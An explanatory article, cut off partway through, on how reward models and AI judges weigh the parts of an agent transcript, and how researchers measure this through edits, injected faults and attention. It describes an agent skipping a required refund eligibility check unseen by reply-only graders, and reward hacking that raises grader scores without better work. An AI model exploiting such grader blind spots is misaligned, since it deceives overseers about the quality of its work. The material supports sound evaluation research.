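# Which parts of a transcript do reward models and AI judges actually read?

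## What does a grader receive, and what does it mean to say that it reads a part?

Reward models and AI judges score the work of other AI systems. Developers use these scores to train models to produce higher-scoring output, and to evaluate models in place of human judgment. Earlier graders mostly scored one reply to one question. Agents, which are language models that carry out a task by calling software tools over many steps, produce much longer records. A score can depend on some parts of such a record and hardly at all on the rest.

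A *grader* is any such scoring system. A reward model is a grader that outputs a number rating the quality of a response. A judge is a language model prompted to give a verdict or score, usually with written reasons.

### The parts of a transcript

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk where an agent handles refund requests with seven tools and a written procedure. The agent must first establish who the customer is, then find the order and the refund policy that covers it. Only after an eligibility check may it pay out, in exactly the authorised amount, and it finishes by answering the customer. Nothing forces it to follow these steps. The payment tool will refund an order whose eligibility nobody has checked, and one of the faults in the testbed exploits that. With an invented amount and wording, the faulty run looks like this:

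| Part | Content in the refund case |
|---|---|
| Request | A customer wants a refund on an order. Verify her, check the policy, confirm eligibility, refund or escalate, and reply. |
| Reasoning | A short thought before each action, such as "The item can be returned, so I will refund it." |
| Tool calls | Fetch the customer, look up the order, read the policy, refund €80. The eligibility check is missing. |
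| Tool results | The customer's record, an order total of €80, a policy with a 30-day window and no restocking fee, a confirmation of the refund. |
| Final reply | "Your refund of €80 is on its way." |
| Caveats | None. An honest one would have admitted that the agent never confirmed eligibility. |

The customer happened to be eligible, so the right person received the right amount. The faulty run was made by a single edit that removed the check from a correct transcript, called its *clean parent*. Both transcripts have the same final reply.

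The transcript is the whole record of a run, which some papers call a trajectory or a trace. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes it from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the agent stops. For example, an agent can say at the end of a transcript that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. In the refund case, the outcome is a correct entry in the payment records.

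A grader's *view* is the part of the transcript that the developer includes in its input. Two graders in one training run can have different views. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a helpfulness reward model that scored only the model's final summary and a safety reward model that also scored the reasoning, because harmful content might appear there. Graders do not always have the view the developer intended. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (CoT is chain of thought, a model's written reasoning), graders accidentally had access to the reasoning in some of OpenAI's training runs, and reasoning was also exposed in 8% of training episodes for three Anthropic models. In the report that Redwood reviewed, OpenAI kept its aim of not grading the reasoning.

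### Kinds of grader

Most reward models learn from comparisons. People, or another language model, look at two responses to one request and mark the better one. Developers then take a language model, add a small layer that turns its internal state into a single number, and train it to give the preferred response the higher number. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the training rule from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to request $x$. The probability that the chosen response $y_c$ beats the rejected response $y_r$ is then

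$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability. Scores of 2.0 and 0.5 differ by 1.5, which gives a probability of about 0.82. Scores of 102 and 100.5 give exactly the same figure. Only differences enter the formula, so one score from such a model has little meaning alone.

The number comes from the model's internal state at the last token, the final word-piece of the text. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard recipe, which leaves the outputs at all other tokens unused. Every earlier token can still influence that last state, but the training label records only which response won, not which part of it made it better. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn that reward models of this type may rely more on length or formatting,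 which often accompany the preferred response, than on its substance.

An outcome reward model is trained on solutions, each labelled by whether its final answer is correct. In the usual version, the model predicts at every token the probability that the answer is correct, and all the tokens share the same label. If a solution reaches the right answer through a bad step, the model therefore learns to associate that step with success. Lambert notes that reasoning errors never enter the training signal. If someone labelled the refund by its amount alone, the skipped check would count as part of a correct run. Some newer versions answer in words. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes one that receives a problem, a solution and then a question asking whether the answer is correct, and outputs yes or no.

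A process reward model scores each step. Its training data carry a label at the end of every step, often correct, neutral or incorrect, and its score for a step depends on the request and everything up to that point. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the total reward as a sum over the steps $z_1, \dots, z_T$:

$$R_{\text{proc}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(x, z_{1:t})$$

Such labels cost more to collect, and a badly specified process reward is easier to exploit. Omissions are also hard to label. A check that never happened has no step of its own, so the error has to be marked on a neighbouring step. Mohammadi marks it on the refund call, the action that required the check first.

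A prompted judge needs no training of its own. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes it as a function $\hat{y} = J(x, C)$, where $x$ is here the thing under evaluation and $C$ is whatever else the developer supplies, such as a reference answer, worked examples, or a *rubric* (a written list of criteria for the judge to apply). The judge may compare two candidates or grade one at a time. Without a rubric, the prompt usually names a few broad qualities. The prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, for example, lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and similar qualities. It also instructs the judge to ignore the length and order of the answers, though whether a judge does so has to be tested. A judge of this kind can't see files, database records or live web pages that appear in neither $x$ nor $C$. Developers also train language models to write reasons and then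 a verdict. These generative reward models fall between the two families, and their input looks much like a judge's.

For some tasks, the grader can be a program called a verifier, which compares the final answer with a reference and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek-AI had its model put the answer to a maths problem in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a simple rule could check it, and ran code against test cases. In training DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the company's first reasoning model in the R1 line, a second rule rewarded the model for placing its reasoning between the proper tags. This second reward depended on whether a reasoning section was there, regardless of its content. For an agent, a program can check the end state in the same way, so the faulty refund passes because the payment record shows €80.

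### What happens to the score

In reinforcement learning the score serves as the reward. The *policy* is the model in training: it produces outputs, the grader scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. DeepSeek-AI sampled 16 outputs for each question and turned each output's reward $r_i$ into an advantage, its distance from the group's average in standard deviations:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

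Suppose a check of the payment record gives four attempts at the refund rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If one successful attempt confirmed eligibility and the other did not, both still get +1, so the reward does not train the policy to prefer the one that did.

Reward hacking is raising the grader's score without doing the task better. For example, an agent whose judge sees only its replies might learn to write warmer replies while still skipping the check. DeepSeek-AI cited this risk as a reason for not using trained reward models on reasoning tasks. It did use them for general requests, but in the last stage of training it applied preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer exposure could lead to hacking.

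The same grader can also be used without changing the policy. In best-of-N sampling, one of the uses *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) surveys, the policy writes N responses, the grader scores them and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so Bradley-Terry scores work even though they have no fixed zero. But the choice can depend only on what affects the score, so a grader that reads only the reply can't distinguish a careful refund from a careless one when the replies are the same.

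In evaluation the level of the score does matter, because someone uses it to report a pass rate or hold back a release. Developers often combine several graders. Anthropic sketches a refund evaluation with a rubric on empathy, clarity and grounding in the policy, a check that the system recorded the refund, a list of required tool calls and a limit of ten turns. The required calls are to verify identity, process a refund of at most 100 and send a confirmation. Checking eligibility is not on the list, so a run like the one above could pass everything. The sketch is only an illustration, but it shows how much the result depends on what the author thought to write down. Anthropic also advises that it is often better to grade what the agent produced than the path it took, since agents find valid routes that nobody anticipated. That advice is sensible when any route will do, but it fits this support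 desk badly because the procedure is itself a requirement here.

### Three meanings of "read"

When people say that a grader reads the tool calls, they may mean only that its input includes them. This is easy to check, and if the tool calls are missing, the grader can't read them in any stronger sense either. A judge that receives only the request and the reply gets identical input for the faulty refund run and the clean run it was made from, so it can't tell them apart. It may still flag the faulty run, but it will flag the clean one just as often.

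A stronger claim is that editing the part changes the score when the rest of the transcript stays fixed. The size of that change is the grader's *sensitivity* to the part. If a judge receives the entire refund transcript but its rubric covers only tone, restoring the eligibility check might not change its score. Similarly, a judge in Mohammadi's tests received every step but still accepted most of the promises that the author had invented and added to replies, such as the cancellation of a subscription that no tool result mentioned. Sensitivity also varies from part to part. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025), truncating the question changed the scores of maths reward models least, while altering its numbers changed them considerably.

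Even a large change in the score can be in the wrong direction or happen for the wrong reason. A reward model that favours short transcripts would score the faulty refund above its clean parent, which is one call longer. The tool calls would affect the score, but in the wrong direction. A reward model that favours long transcripts would correctly score the faulty run lower, but because of its length rather than the missing eligibility check. If a pointless second lookup of the order replaced that check, the score would recover even though eligibility was still unchecked. The strongest meaning of "read" therefore requires the score to move in the right direction and for the right reason, and a single edit can establish only the direction.

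A reward model that outputs only a number gives no reasons to inspect, so the main way to find out what it read is to make further edits to the transcript. Judges also write explanations, which can be checked. The judge in Mohammadi's tests detected 257 faults and misnamed 74 of them, although some of those names were defensible readings of an ambiguous fault. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example, in which a user asks for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a 100-character limit. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, prefer the same response as human experts, but for different reasons. o3's stated reasons include that the losing response breaks the limit and never names the product. o3-mini praises the winner's emojis and its heading, which labels the ads as under 100 characters, but never checks their length. o3's reasons match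 three of the experts' four points, while o3-mini's match none. The best of 19 models recovered only about 40% of the human reasons, though the number of reasons each model could list was capped.

Lai and colleagues measured how often a correct verdict came with unsound reasons. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, the share ranged from 5.6% for Gemini-3-Pro to 59.0% for RRM-32B, a specialised generative reward model. Gemini-3-Pro's figure is probably too low, because it also wrote the reference reasons and decided whether each judge's reasons matched them. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, address the same problem by training judges to prefer the better-justified of several judgments that share a correct verdict. In all of this work, the written reasons are the judge's own account, which may differ from what produced the verdict.

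The gap may matter a good deal in training. Lai and colleagues trained the same small policy under two graders with nearly equal accuracy on HelpSteer3, 74.1% for Qwen3-14B and 74.7% for RRM-32B. Qwen3-14B gave unsound reasons for 40.0% of its correct verdicts, and RRM-32B for 59.0%. Reward rose steadily under both graders, but the policy trained under Qwen3-14B kept improving on separate tests, while the one trained under RRM-32B collapsed. This is only one pair of graders, and they also differ in size and training, so the comparison can't show that unsound reasons caused the collapse. But the graders' benchmark accuracy did not predict which of them was safe to train against.

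## How is a grader's use of each part measured?

To measure sensitivity, a researcher edits one part of a transcript, has the grader score both versions, and checks whether the scores differ by more than two gradings of the unchanged transcript would. In the refund case, the researcher could restore the eligibility check, delete the agent's thoughts or change the amount in the reply. The result depends on the edit as well as the part, since a judge's score may change when a tool call is missing but not when the call has a wrong argument.

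### Turning score changes into one number

Write $\tau_i$ for the $i$-th of $n$ transcripts, $\tau_i'$ for its edited copy and $s$ for the score. The mean signed change $D$ and the mean absolute change $A$ are

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(s(\tau_i') - s(\tau_i)\big), \qquad A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|s(\tau_i') - s(\tau_i)\big|$$

If deleting the reasoning raises half of the scores by one point and lowers the other half by one point, $D$ is 0 and $A$ is 1. Anyone who looked only at $D$ would wrongly conclude that the grader ignores the reasoning. Each reward model has its own scale, so the raw size of either number means little. Researchers therefore usually divide the change by a standard deviation before they compare reward models.

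Many judges return a verdict instead of a score. Let $v$ be 1 if the judge flags a transcript as faulty and 0 if it does not. The verdict flip rate $F$ is the share of transcripts whose verdict changes after the edit. When each edited copy contains a fault and the original is its clean parent, the signed version of the same count is paired discrimination, $\Delta$:

$$F = \frac{b_{10} + b_{01}}{n}, \qquad \Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(v(\tau_i') - v(\tau_i)\big) = \frac{b_{10} - b_{01}}{n}$$

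Here $b_{10}$ counts the pairs in which the judge flags only the faulty copy, and $b_{01}$ those in which it flags only the clean parent. Take two judges that each grade 50 faulty runs and their 50 clean parents, with invented results:

| | Faulty runs flagged | Clean parents flagged | Recall | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 38 of 50 | 38 of 50 | 76% | 0 |
| Judge B | 30 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 60% | +0.50 |

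Recall is the share of faulty runs that a judge flags. Judge A has higher recall than Judge B, but it flags runs without faults just as often, so its flags don't indicate whether a run is faulty. Judge B is much better at detecting faults, even though it misses 20 of them.

Real judges can behave like Judge A. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested six open-weight judges on an agent that works with medical records. When the judges saw only the task and the final answer, they flagged 56% of correct runs, and their $\Delta$ was −0.01 on errors that left the answer unchanged.

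Verdicts can change within pairs even when $\Delta$ is 0. Judge A might have given both members of every pair the same verdict, or it might have flagged only the faulty copy in 10 pairs and only the clean parent in 10 others, which would make its flip rate 40%. Judges with the same $\Delta$ can also differ in how many false alarms they raise. A judge that flags every faulty run and half of the clean ones has a $\Delta$ of +0.50, as Judge B does, but if 5% of real runs were faulty, about 10% of its warnings would be right, compared with 24% of Judge B's. Reporting both flag rates next to the difference is safer.

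For reward models that compare two responses, the flip rate is how often editing one response reverses the preference. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) measures it by making the preferred response worse, or the rejected one better, in one respect at a time. The rate is easy to interpret, but it misses any change in score too small to close the gap between the two responses.

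### Regrading without an edit

Judges usually sample their words at random, so grading the same input twice can produce different verdicts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare the same two responses 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict for their question. The responses were hard to compare because they were deliberately close in quality, and their order varied between trials, so some of the variation comes from order. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, which should remove the randomness, reduced the inconsistency but did not eliminate it.

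A departure rate compares each grading with the judge's majority verdict, while a flip rate compares one grading with another, so the two are not directly comparable. If only two verdicts are possible and a judge departs from its majority verdict with probability $p$, two independent gradings disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 24% for $p = 0.14$. An edit that flips 24% of such verdicts may therefore have had no effect.

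On standard benchmarks, repeated runs usually agree more closely. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports agreement between repeated runs of 14 judges as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The values range from 0.917 to 0.992 on MT-Bench and from 0.840 to 0.979 on JudgeBench, whose response pairs differ in correctness. Newer judges are not always more consistent. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o-mini reached 0.959, while the much newer GPT-5.4 reached 0.932. Ghafouri's judges repeated their verdict in 93.4% of cases. Overall decisions are noisier when a response must satisfy every rubric item to pass. If each of 20 ratings independently had a 1% chance of changing, at least one would change in 18% of regradings. For this reason, *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, measures its judges' consistency on single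 rubric items as well as on the overall decision.

An average noise level can also mislead, because noise varies between questions. Each of Yagubyan's judges was perfectly consistent on 8 to 10 of the 29 questions and had a departure rate above 20% on 8 others. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026), a tool for auditing judges, handles this by grading every unedited item several times. It uses the most common verdict or the mean score as the item's baseline, and the disagreement between repeats as the measure of noise. In one audit of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reordering the rubric's criteria changed 15.9% of the scores by more than the permitted one point, compared with 4.0% for plain repeats. A judge with low noise can still be sensitive to edits. On a set of web-search comparisons, the small model Gemma 3 4B changed at most 0.4% of its verdicts when asked again, but at least 13.8%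 after edits that kept the meaning.

The grader should also run on the same software for both versions of a transcript. When Mohammadi moved a judge to a newer version of the program that serves the model, the judge's recall on one type of fault dropped by as much as 54 points, even though its input had not changed.

### Edits that should change the score and edits that should not

A large change is good news after some edits and bad news after others. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measure both. Let $J(x)$ be the verdict on an item and $Tx$ the item after an edit $T$. Then

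$$S = \Pr\big[J(x) = J(Tx)\big] \ \text{for edits that preserve the correct verdict}, \qquad R = \Pr\big[J(x) \neq J(Tx)\big] \ \text{for edits that change it}$$

$S$ and $R$ are informative only together, because a judge that always gives the same verdict has $S = 1$ and $R = 0$, and one that changes its verdict after every edit has $S = 0$ and $R = 1$.

The judges had to decide whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. Some edits should have changed the verdict, because they widened a claim about one river basin to all basins or removed a "may". Control edits changed only format, register or clause order. Averaged over seven judges, $S$ was 0.945 and $R$ was 0.319, so the verdict stayed the same after almost all of the control edits, but also after about two thirds of the edits that should have changed it.

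Which group an edit belongs to depends on what the grader is supposed to assess. Making a reply more formal should not change a score for correctness, but it may rightly change a score for tone. Someone has to classify each edited item, and a language model given this job may miss the same things the judge misses. Chen and colleagues used three human annotators, who did not know which sentence had been edited. One type of edit was meant to strengthen a claim by restating a single observation as a lasting property, but the annotators found that only 58% of these edits made the claim stronger.

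Ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to $R$. On school maths problems, Hassell and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna judged 96.8% of the original answers correctly, but changed its verdict on only 41.1% of the correct answers after a language model deliberately made them worse. The figure was 54.9% when a different model wrote the worsened answers, so a detection rate depends partly on how obvious the damage is.

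### Deletion and shuffling

Deletion is the simplest edit, but its results are easy to misread because the deleted text may be restated elsewhere. If someone removes the tool result that gives the order total of €80 from the refund transcript, the refund call and the final reply still contain the amount, so the score may not change even if the judge checked the total carefully. Redundancy could also partly explain why truncating the question has little effect on maths reward models, since solutions often repeat the numbers they use. One way around this is to delete all the copies of a fact together, and then each copy alone. If only the joint deletion changes the score, the grader uses the fact but doesn't depend on any single copy.

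Deletion can also make a grader seem to use a part more than it does. A transcript with a part missing may be unlike anything in the grader's training data, and the score may drop because the input is odd. For example, a tool result that answers no visible call looks like a corrupted record, whatever it contains. Jiang and colleagues rule out random replacement of characters and words for a related reason. Their edited responses must be well-formed text and stay close to the original. Deletion also shortens the transcript, and some graders favour longer ones. Removing an equally long, unimportant passage from somewhere else gives a rough estimate of how much of the change comes from length and disruption.

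Shuffling replaces one part of a transcript with the same part from another, for example by putting the reasoning about one refund before the tool calls for a different one. Unlike deletion, this keeps the input's usual shape and roughly its usual length. If the score doesn't change even though the reasoning is about the wrong order, this is stronger evidence than deletion gives that the grader ignores that part. A drop in score is harder to interpret. The grader may have used the reasoning, or it may only have detected a mismatch, such as a change in the customer's name. Swapping parts between two attempts at the same task avoids such obvious mismatches, but the parts may then be so similar that there is little difference to detect.

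### Rewriting, and how RATE corrects for it

Researchers can't delete a quality such as length or confidence, so they ask a language model to rewrite the text and change only that quality. The model usually changes other things too. Chen and colleagues wanted to pad claims without changing them, but their model inserted phrases such as "as is often observed", which assert something new. Annotators found that 67% of the edits in the first batch changed the claim. Revising the instructions three times didn't help. An automatic check against a list of such phrases lowered the figure to 11%, but the annotators still disagreed so much about these edits that the team dropped them.

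Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, try to cancel the side effects of imperfect rewrites by rewriting twice. They want to estimate the average effect of an attribute on the reward, with everything else in the response held fixed. The naive estimate compares the average reward of responses that have the attribute with the average of those that don't, so it also includes the effects of whatever else tends to accompany the attribute. Comparing each response with a single rewrite that changes the attribute is better, but only one of the two texts then has the side effects of rewriting.

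RATE rewrites the altered copy back again and compares the two rewrites. Let $w_i$ be 1 if response $y_i$ to prompt $x_i$ has the attribute and 0 if not, let $\text{Re}(y, w)$ be a rewrite of $y$ that gives the attribute the value $w$, and let $R$ now stand for the reward. Then

$$\delta_i = \begin{cases} R\big(x_i, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y_i,0),1)\big) - R\big(x_i, \text{Re}(y_i,0)\big) & \text{if } w_i = 1 \\[4pt] R\big(x_i, \text{Re}(y_i,1)\big) - R\big(x_i, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y_i,1),0)\big) & \text{if } w_i = 0 \end{cases} \qquad \widehat{\text{ATE}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i$$

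where ATE stands for average treatment effect.

To test RATE on a case where the effect should be zero, the researchers estimated how much starting with a vowel changes the reward a model gives a film review. They then added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One such review had a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and corrected the typos without being asked, and the reward rose to −5.6. Judging by this rewrite alone, the opening vowel seems to lower the reward by two points. A second rewrite made the review start with a vowel again, still without typos, and the reward stayed at −5.6. RATE compares the two rewrites, so its estimate for this review is 0. Over the whole dataset, the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further from zero as the typos increased, while RATE's stayed close to zero.

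The proof that RATE is unbiased assumes that the side effects of a rewrite don't depend on its direction, and that their effect on the reward simply adds to the attribute's effect. The first assumption would fail if the rewriter added hedges when making a review negative but not when making one positive.

RATE found much smaller effects of length, complexity and helpfulness on leading reward models' scores than the naive method did, and larger effects of sentiment. Reber and colleagues conclude that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive estimates. One model designed to remove another model's length bias had also improved less than it had seemed to. These tests all used single replies. In principle, the same estimator could be applied to one part of an agent's transcript, provided that the rest is copied unchanged into both versions and the rewritten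 part stays consistent with it.

### Reward Auditor: ten perturbations with statistical control

A reward model that outputs a number involves no sampling, so grading the same transcript again gives the researcher little new information. The uncertainty is whether the same change would appear on a new set of transcripts. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) address this with a statistical test in *Reward Auditor*. For each pair of responses, they compute the Bradley-Terry probability that the reward model assigns to the preferred one, before and after an edit. If the gap between the two scores shrinks from 1.5 to 0.8, that probability falls from 0.82 to 0.69, even though the preferred response still scores higher.

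Let $\Delta M_i$ be the drop for pair $i$. The effect size is the mean drop divided by the standard deviation of the drops. To check whether the effect could be due to chance, the test randomly flips the signs of the drops $B$ times and counts the number of times $c$ that the test statistic is at least as large as the one from the original drops. The p-value is $(c+1)/(B+1)$.

The audit covers ten kinds of edit. Five add noise to the prompt: quotation marks around key phrases, extra spaces near punctuation, a random username, a random web link, and typos. The other five change the responses, by lengthening them, adding Markdown structure, substituting synonyms, translating them, or translating and restructuring them together. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, a model with no weakness at all would still fail at least one 40% of the time. Zang and colleagues therefore adapt the Benjamini-Hochberg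 procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the reported ones. With $L$ tests and a target share $\alpha$, it finds the largest $k$ for which at least $k$ tests satisfy

$$\hat p_i \le \frac{\alpha k}{L\,\hat w_i}$$

The weight $\hat w_i$ is the estimated probability that the edit has no real effect, so the threshold is looser where real effects are common. For $L = 10$, $\alpha = 0.05$ and $k = 3$, the threshold is 0.015 at a weight of 1 and 0.03 at a weight of 0.5.

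On chat data, translating the responses significantly lowered the confidence of 22 of the 26 reward models in the audit, while adding extra spaces around punctuation in the prompt did so for only three. It is less clear whether each drop is a fault in the model. The paper first presents synonym substitution and translation as edits that keep the meaning, but later describes them as altering the response's "semantic core". If a synonym makes the better response worse, lower confidence in that response may be correct.

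The test is also one-sided, since it checks only for drops in confidence. Markdown structure raised one Skywork model's confidence by about half a standard deviation. The audit doesn't flag this, though a rise is as good evidence as a drop that formatting affects the score. A study of sensitivity would need a two-sided test.

### Injecting one fault

Fault injection starts from a transcript known to be correct and makes one specific edit, so the researcher knows what is wrong and where. Ghafouri began with 193 runs that had passed both the benchmark's own grader and a stricter rule-based check, and made 416 faulty copies with errors such as a tenfold dose or a skipped laboratory test. If the final answer mentioned an altered dose, Ghafouri changed it there too, so that a contradiction would not reveal the error. Another 60 copies had harmless edits, such as reordered fields or an extra zero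 after a decimal. These barely affected the results, so the judges were probably not reacting just to the presence of an edit.

Injected faults can differ from real ones. Some of Mohammadi's copies kept a reply that didn't match the amount refunded, an extra clue that a real agent's transcript would probably lack. His step-checking judge caught 44 of 50 injected early stops, but only 6 of 13 failures that a model had produced on its own.

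A judge may also flag the faulty copy and pass its clean parent without checking the property being tested. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether judges notice that an answer cites an internet standard which a newer one has replaced. Each faulty answer had a correct counterpart with the same citation but a date before the replacement. The test also included citations of older standards that a newer document had amended but not replaced. A catch counted only if the judge's stated reason was that the standard had been replaced. In a pilot, one open model flagged almost every old citation regardless of the date, so it would have scored very well if tested only on the faulty answers.

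Even these controls were incomplete. A judge could still tell replacements from amendments by the overlap in wording, because replacements repeat much of the older document's abstract and amendments mostly don't.

### What a judge is shown and what it is asked

Suppose one judge sees only the reply and has to say whether the agent handled the case well, while another sees the full transcript and has to check each step. If the second does better, the extra material may be the reason, or the instruction may be. Separating them takes four judges, one for each combination. Ghafouri's study contains such a two-by-two comparison. For faults that leave the final answer unchanged, paired discrimination was:

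| Judge sees | Asked for an overall assessment | Asked to examine each step |
|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Full transcript | +0.80 | +0.81 |

The top left and bottom right cells differ by 0.82, but comparing only those two can't explain why. The other two cells show that nearly all of the gap comes from the view. The top row had to be close to zero because the judge can't tell the two runs apart there, so it serves as a check that the experiment works. For faults that do change the answer, the full transcript gave +0.69 with the overall question and +0.59 with the step-by-step one, so the more detailed instruction did slightly worse.

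The instruction can matter more than this. In Mohammadi's version, a judge that saw every step reached +0.69 on faults that left the reply unchanged when told to report only faults that the reply gave reason to suspect, and +1.00 when told to check each step. With the reply alone, the expected result was zero under both instructions. The two studies probably differ because Ghafouri's overall question already asked whether the agent had acted correctly and safely, while Mohammadi's narrower one directed the judge away from the steps. Mohammadi also kept the output format the same in all four conditions, which is a sensible precaution because a form with a blank for the failing step would prompt the judge to look for one.

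## Do attention, attribution scores or a judge's own explanation show what it used?

Editing a transcript and grading it again gives direct evidence of what a grader used, but someone has to write and check the edits, and each one requires another grading. Three other kinds of evidence need only one grading. Attention weights seem to show where in the text a score came from. Simple arithmetic can split a reward model's score into contributions from the model's components. Judges also write down their reasons. Researchers have compared all three with the results of changing the text or the model, and the match is often poor.

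### Attention weights

A reward model computes its score from the internal state at the last token, and attention is how information from the rest of the text gets there. In each layer, every token has three vectors: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The model compares the last token's query with the key of every token $i$, turns the results into weights $\alpha_i$ that add up to 1, and adds up the values in those proportions:

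$$z = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i, \qquad \alpha_i \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the length of the vectors. Each layer does this in parallel in several units called heads. A typical model with 8 billion parameters has 32 layers of 32 heads, which gives 1,024 sets of weights to choose from.

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed using these weights in training. Normally the policy receives its whole reward $r$ at the end of a response and gets no information about which words earned it. Their method gives token $t$ a share of the reward in proportion to the attention it receives from the last token:

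$$\hat r_t = \beta\,\alpha_t\, r + (1-\beta)\, r \cdot \mathbf{1}[t \text{ is the last token}]$$

The setting $\beta$, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the reward is spread across the response's tokens. Each token's weight is its attention in the last layer, averaged over the heads and rescaled so that the weights add up to 1 over the response. If a refund reply scores 2.0, $\beta$ is 1 and the token "80" has a weight of 0.3, that token receives 0.6. Training became faster and more stable with this method. Chan and colleagues also prove that a policy that is optimal for the new reward is optimal for the old one. The proof doesn't depend on what attention means, because the shares add up to the original reward and random shares with the same total would preserve the optimal policy too. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) weights tokens by a judge's attention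 when it gives its verdict, and offers as a hypothesis that tokens with more attention matter more.

One reason to doubt that attention weights show what a model used is that each term in the formula for $z$ is a weight multiplied by a value vector. Suppose one token has a weight of 0.9 and another has a weight of 0.1. If the first token's value vector has no effect on the score and the second's would add 5 points at full weight, the first token contributes 0 points and the second contributes 0.5.

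A token's state also contains information from earlier tokens. *AgentWatcher* (2026), a paper on a monitor for malicious instructions, notes that language models collect information about a stretch of text at tokens such as full stops, which then receive disproportionately high attention. A large attention weight on a full stop may therefore reflect the sentence before it.

The last layer may also be the wrong place to look. In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) traced how two open judges, Themis and Prometheus, respond to a single error in a news summary, such as a swapped name. Using activation patching, they copied internal states from each judge's run on the correct summary into its run on the faulty one, one location at a time, to find which restored the correct summary's rating. In Themis, attention carried information about the error to the last token mainly in layers 13 to 15,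 counting from 0 to 31. In Prometheus, it did so in several bands between layers 14 and 30. The last layer was not among them in either judge. The study covers only errors that changed the rating. Both judges output the rating as text, so a reward model might behave differently.

### "Attention hacking" and its remedy

Zang (2025), in *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation*, argues that reward models attend too much to the end of the text. Zang trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences between chat responses, and divided each test sequence of prompt and response into ten equal parts. Attention built up steadily along the text when the model ranked a pair correctly, but rose abruptly in the later parts when it ranked a pair wrongly. This correlation doesn't show that the late attention caused the errors, because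 the pairs the model got wrong may differ in other ways.

Zang also masked the text progressively from the start, which is better evidence because it changes the input. Accuracy stayed stable until about 80% of the text was masked and then dropped sharply, so the last fifth was enough for most of the model's accuracy. But some of that stability comes from the test itself, because the two responses in a pair answer the same prompt and masking it removes nothing that distinguishes them.

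Zang blames the architecture, in which a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. This restriction alone can't explain why a model would neglect the beginning, because the last token can attend to the entire text. But the model can't interpret early tokens in light of later ones, and it can't compare the two responses directly because it reads each one separately.

The proposed remedy, interaction distillation, uses DeBERTa as a teacher. DeBERTa is a smaller language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. It processes the chosen and rejected responses together, each with its prompt, and its attention runs in both directions. The method uses the reward model's own queries and keys to calculate what its attention would look like if it could also attend across both responses in both directions. A second term in the training objective penalises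 differences between this calculated attention and the teacher's. This adds about 5% to the training time per batch and no extra computation when scoring.

The new reward model averaged 68.1% accuracy on six benchmark categories outside its training data, compared with 64.8% for an ordinary one. GPT-4o compared policies trained with the two reward models and, ignoring ties, preferred the new one's policy in 61% of helpfulness comparisons, 66% of harmlessness comparisons and 62% of summaries. It preferred the new model's policy to the strongest rival method's less often, in 53% to 58% of comparisons. The extra objective therefore seems to make better reward models. Repeating the masking test on the new model would help to show whether it now makes more use of the beginning of the text, but the main results don't include that test.

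### When attention can be trusted

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, tested attention against deletion. They had language models answer questions and summarise documents, and measured how much the probability of each generated sentence fell when parts of the input were removed. Attention averaged over all heads predicted these effects poorly for one of the models, Phi-3.5-mini. The authors then gave each head its own coefficient, so that the estimated influence of a part $s$ is

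$$\text{influence}(s) = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(s)$$

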